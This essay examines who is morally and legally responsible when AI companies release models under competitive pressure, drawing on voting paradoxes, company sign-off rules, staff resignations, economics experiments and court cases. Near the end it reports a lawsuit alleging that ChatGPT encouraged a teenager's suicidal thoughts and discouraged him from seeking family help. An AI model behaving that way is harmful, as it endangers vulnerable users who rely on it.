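A puzzle about voting provides the best argument that a company can be to blame when its members aren't. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a model. The company's rules allow release only if the testing was thorough enough and the safeguards are strong enough, and the directors vote on each question separately.

| | Enough testing? | Strong enough safeguards? | Release? |
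|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes under the rules, no in a direct vote |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

In Pettit's own example, three workers decide whether everybody should take a pay cut to buy a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each votes no on a different question, so each question passes two to one and the group adopts a pay cut that every member opposes.

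A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any rule will sometimes produce inconsistent or missing answers to connected questions like these if it counts everyone's vote equally, treats every question the same way and lets each voter hold any consistent set of opinions. A company that wants a consistent policy may therefore have to adopt a view that most of its directors reject.

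Pettit imagines the spouses of the poorer workers complaining that the pay cut is unfair. According to Braham and van Hees, he thinks the spouses can blame only the group, because each member can truthfully say that he opposed the cut and couldn't have foreseen what the procedure would do. Similarly, Director A could tell the victims of the release that she thought the safeguards were weak, and Director B could tell them that he thought the tests were too short. Pettit wants us to blame the group in such cases partly because people could otherwise organise themselves so that nobody had to answer for the harm they did together.

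Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit's argument is incomplete. They argue that each member's votes helped cause the result, so each member's responsibility depends on whether she could reasonably have voted differently. Director A could have avoided contributing to a release by voting no on both questions, but she would have had to misreport her belief about testing. If it is reasonable to expect that of her, she shares responsibility for the release; otherwise, Pettit's conclusion can stand. Braham and van Hees are more reluctant to expect insincere votes on questions of fact, especially from people chosen for their expertise, and whether a model is safe is largely a question of fact.

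In a real boardroom, however, nobody would need to lie. After the votes, A or B could point out that most directors thought the release unsafe and ask for a vote on the release itself. A director who saw this and kept quiet would be answerable for the release. Pettit's conclusion is more convincing when the members are scattered, vote at different times and never see how their answers combine.

Even then, other people may be to blame. Pettit accepts that individuals can be responsible for designing a group's procedures or carrying out its decisions. If a company's founders knew that their rule could lead the company to release a model most directors thought unsafe, and kept the rule anyway, they are answerable for that. The philosopher Frank Hindriks adds that we can hold people responsible for factual mistakes. If the testing was too short, A and C were wrong about it, and they may be to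 blame if they didn't read the test reports carefully.

A similar problem can arise when only one person decides. Suppose a chief executive thinks the testing and the safeguards each have a 70 per cent chance of being adequate, independently of each other. She might approve each because it is more likely than not to be adequate, but the chance that both are adequate is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If five teams each sign off their own part of a release with 90 per cent confidence, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent. Each team may have done its job well, so the blame for a bad release would fall on whoever should have judged it as a whole.

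### Who signs off a release

At two of the leading companies, one or two people make the final decision, so the voting puzzle hardly applies. The table shows who does what under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (as it stood from October 2024 until version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version).

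| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Whether we know their names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or somebody he designates | The board | Yes for Altman, not necessarily for a designee |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers. It had to hear of the decision before release but had no express veto | Yes: Amodei and Jared Kaplan |
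| Google DeepMind | Staff who write up the case that the model is safe | A governance body such as the AGI Safety Council | Not specified | Only for the leaders of some councils |

These procedures mainly cover models that might be capable of severe harm. Critics are largely right that identifiable people at OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for the decision to release such models. Responsibility is harder to identify at Google DeepMind. The company said in 2025 that Shane Legg, one of its founders, led the AGI Safety Council, but its framework allowed different councils to approve different models, and outsiders couldn't tell from the framework who had approved a particular model.

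OpenAI's safety advisory group can make it harder for the chief executive, Sam Altman, to plead ignorance, but it can't overrule him. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the last word on the group's advice when needed. The chief executive may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. If the group recommends against a release and Altman goes ahead anyway, he has no excuse, whereas the members can fairly say that they advised against it.

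The advisers are protected from blame only up to a point. A chief executive who can't check the technical details himself will depend heavily on what they tell him. If they recommend a release after a careless review, they can hardly excuse themselves by saying that they only gave advice.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company still used the old framework the next month to classify Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If that makes review optional, executives could avoid creating a record of advice they didn't want.

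OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 requires the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might fail. An investigator should ask for this document first. It would show what the company knew when it released the model, and a missing or vague justification would itself be evidence of carelessness.

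Companies can also blur responsibility by reorganising. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the company's head of safety had recently left. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Assigning each risk to one senior person could make it easier to tell who was responsible for missing it. But no one might be responsible for a danger that requires both biological knowledge and hacking, unless someone has the job of assessing the two together.

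### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

A company's rules show who has the authority to stop a release, but that person may not have the power to do it. OpenAI's board had the authority to fire Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days after most employees threatened to quit.

At the time, the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who ran it. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him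 lost their seats.

The employees wanted him back for several reasons, including loyalty and anger at how little the board had explained. They also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt an imminent sale of employee shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors, but he soon regretted his vote and signed the employees' letter. In October 2025, he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He had set out his complaints in a 52-page memo for the independent directors, and he admitted that some of what he told them was second-hand.

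Sutskever also testified that executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Helen Toner, another director, answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's charter supports her in principle, since it puts the company's duty to humanity first. But most of the staff were ready to continue the same work at Microsoft, so destroying the company might not have stopped it.

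The episode doesn't show that employees would defend an unsafe release. According to OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's 2024 review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had also been weak supervisors before they lost their seats. Toner later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Directors need to know about a release in advance to stop it, and they can insist on being told.

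OpenAI has since changed its structure. Its non-profit foundation has a committee, chaired in 2025 by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. The committee's members would therefore share the blame if they knowingly let a dangerous model be released. If they halted a release and the staff and investors forced them to back down, most of the blame would move to the people who forced them.

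### Taking part without deciding

The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers a reason to hold people accountable even if they have no say over a release. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, whether or not their part made any difference. On this view, an airman who meant to do his share of the raid on Dresden is accountable for the raid, even if the city would have burned without his plane.

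A participant in Kutz's sense doesn't have to want the result. An engineer who keeps a training run going overnight may dislike the company's strategy and be working only for her salary, but she still means to do her part in building the model. If building it is reckless, she is taking part in something reckless, and she isn't excused because a colleague would have kept the run going. A cleaner in the same building would do the same work for a bank, so it is much less natural to say that he intends to help build AI models.

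Kutz's principle identifies who is accountable, but not how much blame each person deserves. He thinks the right response also depends on who is responding, so a victim may be entitled to more from a participant than a bystander is. The engineer might owe the victims an honest account of what she knew and some help in repairing the harm, even if she doesn't deserve the same criticism as the chief executive.

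The principle is also easier to apply inside a company than across a race. OpenAI's engineers intend to do their part in OpenAI's work, not Anthropic's, and they would mostly be glad to see Anthropic fail. Kutz accepts that harms people cause without a common plan, such as pollution, need a looser account of responsibility. So an OpenAI engineer is complicit in what OpenAI does, but if OpenAI's pace pushes Anthropic into a mistake, her responsibility for it depends more on whether she could have foreseen it.

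### What the staff know

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would be as responsible.

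Coxon called Anthropic's reasoning a "hubristic gamble" and said people shouldn't settle such a question in a company's internal chat, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, since the attack on Hugging Face had made this more realistic. But he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

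His accusation is about taking part in the race, not any particular shortcut. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead. Four months is a short time to judge a company, but two of his more senior colleagues supported parts of what he said.

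Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

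If Marks is right, the people with the most power to slow down also know the most about why they should, which makes it harder for leaders to shift blame onto their staff. Coxon's comparison of the two companies implies that Anthropic's employees can't plead ignorance, so their defense depends entirely on the argument that a less careful firm would otherwise lead. OpenAI's employees might have some excuse if they haven't grasped the danger, but only if they made a reasonable effort to understand it.

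### Negligent, reckless or justified?

In 2025, users of the forum LessWrong argued about how hard AI lab employees should have tried to understand the danger of AI. The dispute began under a post by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urging people to speak about that danger with more courage. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable objected to calling lab staff evil. He thought most were somewhere between unremarkable people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. He said it was fair to condemn specific acts, such as breaking a commitment or hiding one's beliefs to win favour, but that taking the job was usually not wrong in the same way, because most staff don't believe it does the harm their critics think it does.

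Another participant answered that not knowing the consequences doesn't always excuse people, and that somebody who works hard at a company and then learns it was a scam has some responsibility to help the customers it cheated. The employee agreed that it was reasonable to accuse people at major labs of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and thought this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them.

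They disagreed more about how unusual this failing was. The employee had said that working at an AI lab takes a smaller failure of character than working for a tobacco company, although it could do far more harm. One critic replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. He added that smart people in the AI industry have mostly heard the arguments, and that their chief executives admit the risk. The employee said that most people in the same position would fail to take such arguments seriously. A reader objected that most people are never in that position, and that those who seek so much power over others take on a duty to use it well.

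Both sides could be right, because a person can do something seriously wrong without having an unusually bad character. Many people would fail to question a well-paid job that their friends admire. This is a reason not to call people who take such jobs monsters, but it doesn't reduce the risk to everyone else.

Negligence is also the wrong charge against some of these employees. In criminal law, people are negligent if they should have noticed a serious and unjustified risk but didn't, and reckless if they knew about it and took it anyway. The Anthropic employee wrote that he saw about a 25 per cent chance that his work was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. He has noticed the risk, and he takes it because he believes that his work makes a catastrophe less likely overall. If he has good grounds for that belief, he may be justified. If he doesn't, his conduct is closer to recklessness.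 Negligence fits the OpenAI staff who, by Coxon's account, haven't taken in what is at stake.

### How much blame each person deserves

The strongest reason to blame some people more than others is that they controlled the decision. The chief executive therefore comes first, along with anyone else who has to approve a release. Directors come next if they had the power to reverse the decision and enough information to see that they should. A director who tries to stop a release and fails deserves much less blame than one who never asks about it.

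Investors vary more in how much influence they have. A pension saver whose fund automatically buys every large company's shares has almost no control over an AI company and may not know that she owns part of it. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but because it could offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, it helped overturn the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. An investor with that much influence could also insist on better safety tests, and it shares some of the blame if it knows the tests are poor and says nothing.

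Senior researchers often have more control than their job titles suggest. Managers may find it hard to release a model if the people who tested it refuse to vouch for it, and a team leader who resigns may take half the team with her. Sutskever's position was unusual because he was chief scientist and also sat on the board. Senior researchers also have less excuse for relying on somebody else's assessment of the danger, since they usually make that assessment themselves.

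An ordinary engineer has little control on her own, but the 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed that employees can overrule a board if they act together, and they organised in a weekend. Colleagues who share offices and chat channels can coordinate far more easily than rival companies can, so by Friedenberg and Halpern's measure they deserve more blame than those companies if they fail to. Still, the employees who demanded Altman's return were protecting their jobs and the value of their shares. It would be harder to get 700 signatures on a letter demanding a delay that would cost everybody money.

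Profiting from a decision matters less to blame than controlling it. Suppose two directors approve the release of a model for the same reasons, and one owns $100 million of the firm's shares while the other owns none. They have done the same thing, so it is hard to see why the shareholder should be more to blame. But her shares give us reason to check whether she really believed the model was safe or only wanted to believe it. If the model harms people, she may also owe them more compensation.

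Shares also affect how much it costs to refuse. Axios reports that Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep the equity. Both men showed that people can refuse, but we can't blame everyone who doesn't give up a fortune to do so.

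An employee's excuse for staying should depend on how badly refusing would damage her life, though, not on how much money she would lose. Otherwise a company could excuse its staff by paying them more, which would be odd. A researcher who would forfeit $10 million by resigning could probably live comfortably without it, so she has a weaker excuse than someone with a sick child and no savings.

When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the company, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Employees can also stay and push for better decisions while they still have some influence over them. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory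 group's recommendations, though the company may withhold highly sensitive details.

Asking for a summary of a model's test results is much less risky for an employee than quitting. A foreign engineer on an American H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer or change her immigration status, so resigning could force her to leave the country. She has a good excuse for staying, but if she suspects the model she works on is unsafe, she should at least ask what the tests found.

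## Do people behave worse when they can say that others would have done it?

An engineer who thinks her company would quickly replace her, and a chief executive who thinks a rival would release the same model, may find it easier to do something they believe is wrong. Economists have run experiments to test whether people behave worse in such situations. The results can't settle whether these people have a good excuse, because a bad excuse can also change behaviour.

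### A mouse or ten euros

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany 10 euros to let a healthy young mouse die. About 46 per cent of those who chose alone took the money. Others traded in a market, where each seller in charge of a mouse bargained with buyers, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. About three-quarters of the sellers would accept 10 euros or less. According to a summary quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), prices fell steeply when many buyers and sellers traded together.

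Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2013) called that claim unfounded in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* and argued that the results support the opposite conclusion. Other economists pointed out that the sellers had traded repeatedly, while the people who decided alone had done so only once. When they had people repeat both kinds of decision, the difference disappeared. The falling prices are also weak evidence, since competition can lower prices without changing anybody's morals.

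Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the excuse caused it. A seller in a market shares the guilt with a buyer, is busy haggling and may see other people trading. Any of these might make killing the mouse easier, as might the thought that somebody else would trade anyway.

### Groups of eight

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) left out the market and varied how likely one person's choice was to decide the outcome. In their first experiment, 124 people chose alone between 10 euros and the life of one mouse. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Everyone who chose the money received it, but if even one member of a group chose it, all eight of the group's mice died. Nobody knew what the others were choosing.

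In a second experiment, participants could keep 10 euros or let 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, if one member kept the money, the whole group's donation of 120 euros was lost. Some groups chose at the same time, and in others each person could see what earlier members had done. Most participants then faced a surprise second round.

| Choice | People | Took the money | Took it in the second round |
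|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, alone | 124 | 46.0 per cent | No second round |
| Mice, eight people at once | 128 | 58.6 per cent | No second round |
| Charity, alone | 121 | 39.7 per cent | Almost unchanged |
| Charity, eight people at once | 120 | 58.3 per cent | 70.8 per cent |
| Charity, eight people in turn | 240 | 72.1 per cent | 86.3 per cent |

More people took the money in groups, and the groups' results were far worse than these percentages suggest. Every group whose members chose simultaneously lost its mice or its donation, because it took only one member choosing the money to cause the loss. The statistical evidence is modest for the mice (*p* = 0.04) and stronger for the donations (*p* = 0.004).

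When people chose in turn, 43 per cent of those who went first took the money, much like those who chose alone. But once somebody had destroyed the donation, only 8 of the 153 people who chose later turned the money down. Those people could say that somebody else had already taken the money, which the first person to take it couldn't. Similarly, the first AI company to drop a safety test that all its rivals still run has a weaker excuse than the companies that follow, because they can point to what it did.

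In the second round, 77 per cent of the people who went first took the money. Most of those who had held back the first time had seen a later member destroy the donation anyway. An executive who delays a model and sees her rivals carry on may also conclude that holding back makes no difference.

### When refusing is worth it

A short calculation explains why people who care about mice might still take the money. Suppose saving all eight mice is worth *V* euros to a participant, and she thinks there is a probability *q* that the other seven people will all refuse the money. Her own refusal saves the mice only if they do. It is therefore worth *qV* to her and costs her 10 euros, so she does better to refuse only if

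*qV* > 10.

Falk and colleagues estimate from people's choices and beliefs that saving the eight mice was worth about 71 euros to the average participant. That participant should refuse the 10 euros if she thinks there is more than a 14 per cent chance that the other seven will refuse too. Given how people actually chose, the chance that seven random participants would all refuse was only about 0.2 per cent, so the expected value of refusing was about 15 cents. If all eight had refused, each would have given up 10 euros, and they would have saved the mice, which was worth 71 euros to the average participant.

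The choice is therefore an assurance game. The less likely participants thought it was that their choice would matter, the more likely they were to take the money, which fits the calculation. Most overestimated how much their choice mattered, so more accurate beliefs would probably have led even more of them to take it. Still, about 18 per cent of those who were certain they couldn't save the mice refused to help kill them.

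Group size also matters. Falk and colleagues estimate that if groups of three had decided about the eight mice, the share taking the money could have settled at 14 or about 86 per cent, depending on what people expected of one another. In groups of eight, they estimate, almost everybody who weighed the consequences would eventually take it. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people's values vary, but they fit the earlier finding that adding firms makes a race harder to slow. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whether they maintain restraint may depend on what they expect of one another.

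### Putting the excuse into words

Unlike the studies of groups, Danzer and Holzmann's *Excuse My Behavior* (2025) kept people's situation the same and changed what they read about it. The preliminary draft covers 2,369 people in Germany, who chose between cheaper products and more expensive ones with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost 25 euros more. The researchers picked a fifth of the participants at random and carried out one of each person's choices, by paying them the price difference or by donating to a project that cuts emissions.

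Some participants read that the flight would leave anyway and that somebody else might take the seat if they didn't. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who had read nothing. The same excuse raised the share choosing an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the evidence for this is weaker. It had no clear effect on whether people bought apples from New Zealand or Germany. People who read only the facts, such as that seats were still available, made about the same choices as people who had read nothing, so the excuse itself seems to have had some effect.

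Appeals to waste worked better as an excuse. Participants who read that the seat might stay empty if they didn't take it were 12.1 points more likely to fly, and similar appeals affected all three choices. AI executives can make the same appeal about a model that has already cost a billion dollars to train. It is a poor reason to release the model if it is unsafe, but it may be more tempting than saying that a rival would do it anyway.

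### When a norm blocks the excuse

People may be less willing to excuse an act by saying that someone else would have done it if everyone around them thinks the act is wrong. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an early version of their study, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that participants didn't use this excuse, which economists call the replacement excuse, when a social norm condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to be selfish if someone else would have made the selfish choice in their place.

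In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) originally claimed only that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. Danzer and Holzmann also describe a 2024 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, in which moral restraint in a market collapsed completely when participants had the excuse. The participants used it even though they agreed that doing so was wrong.

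A norm therefore probably has to be both accepted and clear enough that people notice when somebody breaks it. Most people would agree that a company shouldn't release a model its own safety staff think is dangerous. They agree much less on whether eight weeks of testing is enough or twelve are necessary, so the excuse that others would have done the same is likely to have more influence on that decision.

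### Does competition itself corrupt people?

The replacement excuse is only one way competition might affect behaviour. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of competition more generally in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited researchers around the world to design online experiments comparing people who competed with people who didn't, and randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs they received. The 45 experiments that went ahead had 18,123 participants in total, or about 400 each.

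In one of these experiments, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. They earned 10 pence for each answer they claimed, plus another 70 pence in the competitive version if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another experiment, participants competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers usually call even an effect of 0.2 small. An effect of 0.09 would raise the share of people who let a mouse die from 46 to roughly 49 per cent, whereas Falk and Szech found about 75 per cent in their markets.

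The results also varied widely. Four designs gave strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one gave strong evidence of the opposite. Huber and colleagues calculate that a researcher who picked one of these designs at random could have found anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial one of 0.31. They found no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams rated most highly.

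A single striking experiment can therefore exaggerate the effect of competition, especially since striking results are easier to publish. Huber and colleagues avoided this bias by fixing their methods in advance and reporting every result. Their average also has limits, because all the experiments took place online between strangers.

A small average effect of competition doesn't refute the findings about groups of eight, because most competitors in these experiments had no reason to think somebody else would do the same harm if they didn't. But the finding that one design can mislead also applies to those groups. One research team ran both experiments, mostly on students in Bonn.

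Competition may also affect losers more than winners. One of the 45 teams covered in Medical Xpress (2023) reported that only people who had lost a number-guessing game became more dishonest afterwards, by 0.34 standard deviations. The team hadn't planned to look for this effect, and nobody had yet replicated it. If it holds up, the developers most likely to cut corners would be those that had just fallen behind. Slowing the leader slightly would then do little good if falling behind made the others reckless.

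### Whom observers blame

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied whom people blame when a decision is delegated. One player could split 20 points equally among all four players, or take 9 for herself, give 9 to a second player and leave the other two with 1 each. She could also let the second player choose. One of the two players who risked getting 1 point could then pay to take points from the others.

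When the second player chose the unfair split, the victims mostly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated the decision. Players also delegated much more often when somebody could punish them. Bartling and Fischbacher could predict the punishments fairly well from how much each player's action had raised the probability of the unfair split.

A chief executive who lets a deputy approve a risky release might therefore escape much of the public's anger, even if she chose a deputy she knew would say yes. Similarly, if one company starts a rush and a second cuts its tests to keep up and causes an accident, the public may mostly blame the second. That would be a mistake if the first company knew what its rush would do.

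Delegation can change behaviour as well as blame. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid people according to the numbers they reported from rolling a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When people had a machine report for them and only set how far it should favour profit over accuracy, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. This arrangement let people cheat without telling the machine to lie. Likewise, an executive can tell her staff to release a model before a competitor does without telling them to skip a test.

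When an AI system causes harm, people may blame the human closest to it. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes. When a person and a car shared control and both failed to prevent the crash, participants blamed the person more. With a chatbot or an AI agent, the person blamed could be a customer, even if the developer's executives had decided to release the system early. None of these three experiments asked people to judge a company that blamed its rivals, so they don't show whether the public would accept that excuse.

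### An influence on conduct is not yet an excuse

Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

The participants who took the money weren't forced to, and many others in the same position refused. They were nearly always right that the mice would die anyway, but they all still helped to kill them. Thompson's reply to this excuse suggests that if the excuse cleared one member of the group, it would clear every member.

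People who offer the excuse may not have acted because of it, either. In these experiments, at least about four in ten people took the money when they chose alone and so could not use the excuse. An executive who says that her rivals would have released the same model might have released it even if she had no rivals. Records of her decisions might show whether her rivals' plans influenced her.

### What happens if the public accepts it

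Accepting the excuse could change what people expect of one another and so make the excuse more accurate. In Danzer and Holzmann's survey, people who read the replacement excuse gave a higher estimate, by 3.7 percentage points, of the share of other participants who would choose the flight. If politicians and journalists treat racing as unavoidable for companies, each company has more reason to expect its rivals to race, and each executive can expect less criticism if she joins them.

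The replacement excuse could also weaken the norm that might otherwise stop people from using it. People who read the excuse rated ordinary T-shirts and apples from New Zealand as more socially acceptable, though people who read only the facts also rated them somewhat higher. Ratings for flights did not clearly change. We can infer little from T-shirts about how a society would come to view reckless AI development, but the results give some reason to be careful about what we excuse in public.

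We shouldn't blame people more than they deserve just to keep others in line. It would also be foolish to deny that competitive pressure exists, since companies and governments can't reduce it without describing it. But we can accept that an executive was under pressure, and blame her somewhat less for it, without excusing her completely. She would still have a reason to resist the pressure and to ask for rules that reduce it.

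### From students to chief executives

Falk and colleagues' participants gained 10 euros and knew what would happen to the mice. An AI executive could gain millions, and can tell herself that her model will probably harm nobody. Both differences could make her more likely than a student in Bonn to go ahead. The people who run AI companies may also differ from randomly chosen participants, because people with the strongest objections to racing may have resigned or never applied.

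In the mouse experiment, participants collected their pay in sealed envelopes, so that nobody else could know what they had chosen. Journalists, regulators and employees watch an AI executive much more closely. That scrutiny could make her more careful, but people who expect to answer for a decision also have more reason to want an excuse. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, players passed the decision to someone else more often when somebody could punish them.

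Good advice could also make people either more or less likely to refuse. An honest adviser would have told the participants that their refusal had almost no chance of saving the mice, and more of them might then have taken the money. But a good adviser would tell the chief executive of a leading AI company that the company's decision can have a real effect on the other developers.

Unlike the leaders of rival developers, the participants also couldn't talk to one another. If each group of eight had had five minutes to discuss the mice, some groups might have agreed to turn down the money.

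## Can the law make named people answer for choices made under competition?

Tugboat owners, grocers and bankers were citing competition in court to excuse their choices long before anyone built an AI model. Judges have rarely found that excuse sufficient. But they usually make the company pay, and the people who run it often lose nothing.

### When a whole industry is careless

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time.

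In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He didn't need to go that far to decide the case, since some tugs did carry radios.

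A lab that tests its models for only four weeks can't win a negligence case just by showing that its rivals do the same. Rivals' practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, so a lab that tested for less time than any of them would have a weaker defense.

Hand later suggested a way to decide which precautions the law requires. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*:

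*B* < *PL*.

Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost a lab $500 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so the lab would be careless not to wait. Competition increases the lab's loss from waiting, but much of what it loses goes to its rivals, so the delay costs society less than $500 million. Courts rarely have figures this precise, and for AI the probability would be a guess.

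### The supermarket president

A company usually pays the damages for negligence. American food law can also hold the person in charge liable, as it did with John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The government wrote to Park about the Baltimore warehouse, but inspectors found more signs of rodents there in March 1972.

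The company pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said he had given the job to colleagues he trusted and couldn't have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and he had to pay $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They don't have to prove that he knew about it. If he offers evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, they must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

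The plea of powerlessness is a narrow version of "I had no choice". It might well apply to an engineer who had no say over the launch date, but not to a chief executive who could have postponed the launch, however damaging the delay would have been.

Park's fine was trivial, but judges can send officers to prison under the same doctrine. In 2015 Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company, were each sentenced to three months after their eggs gave thousands of people salmonella. Prosecutors had accepted that neither man knew the eggs were contaminated.

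However, the doctrine applies only where a statute already creates an offence, mainly in laws on food, drugs and pollution. US federal law has no general offence of releasing an unsafe AI model, so prosecutors couldn't use *Park* against a lab's chief executive until Congress created one.

### Did OpenAI hurry to beat Google?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also sued Sam Altman personally. American law holds officers liable only for the company wrongs they took part in, so the Raines have to connect Altman himself to the fault in the product.

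The Raines' complaint alleges that when Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May 2024, he brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Both dates are public, but the Raines still have to prove why OpenAI chose its date and what testing it left out.

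OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, he had broken its terms of use, and the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. When the *Washington Post* reported on the GPT-4o tests in 2024, OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

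None of these defences is that competition from Google left OpenAI no choice. In this lawsuit, competition supports the plaintiffs' case, because it would give Altman a motive to cut the tests. If an executive tells journalists that rivals force her to hurry, a victim's lawyer may later read her words to a jury.

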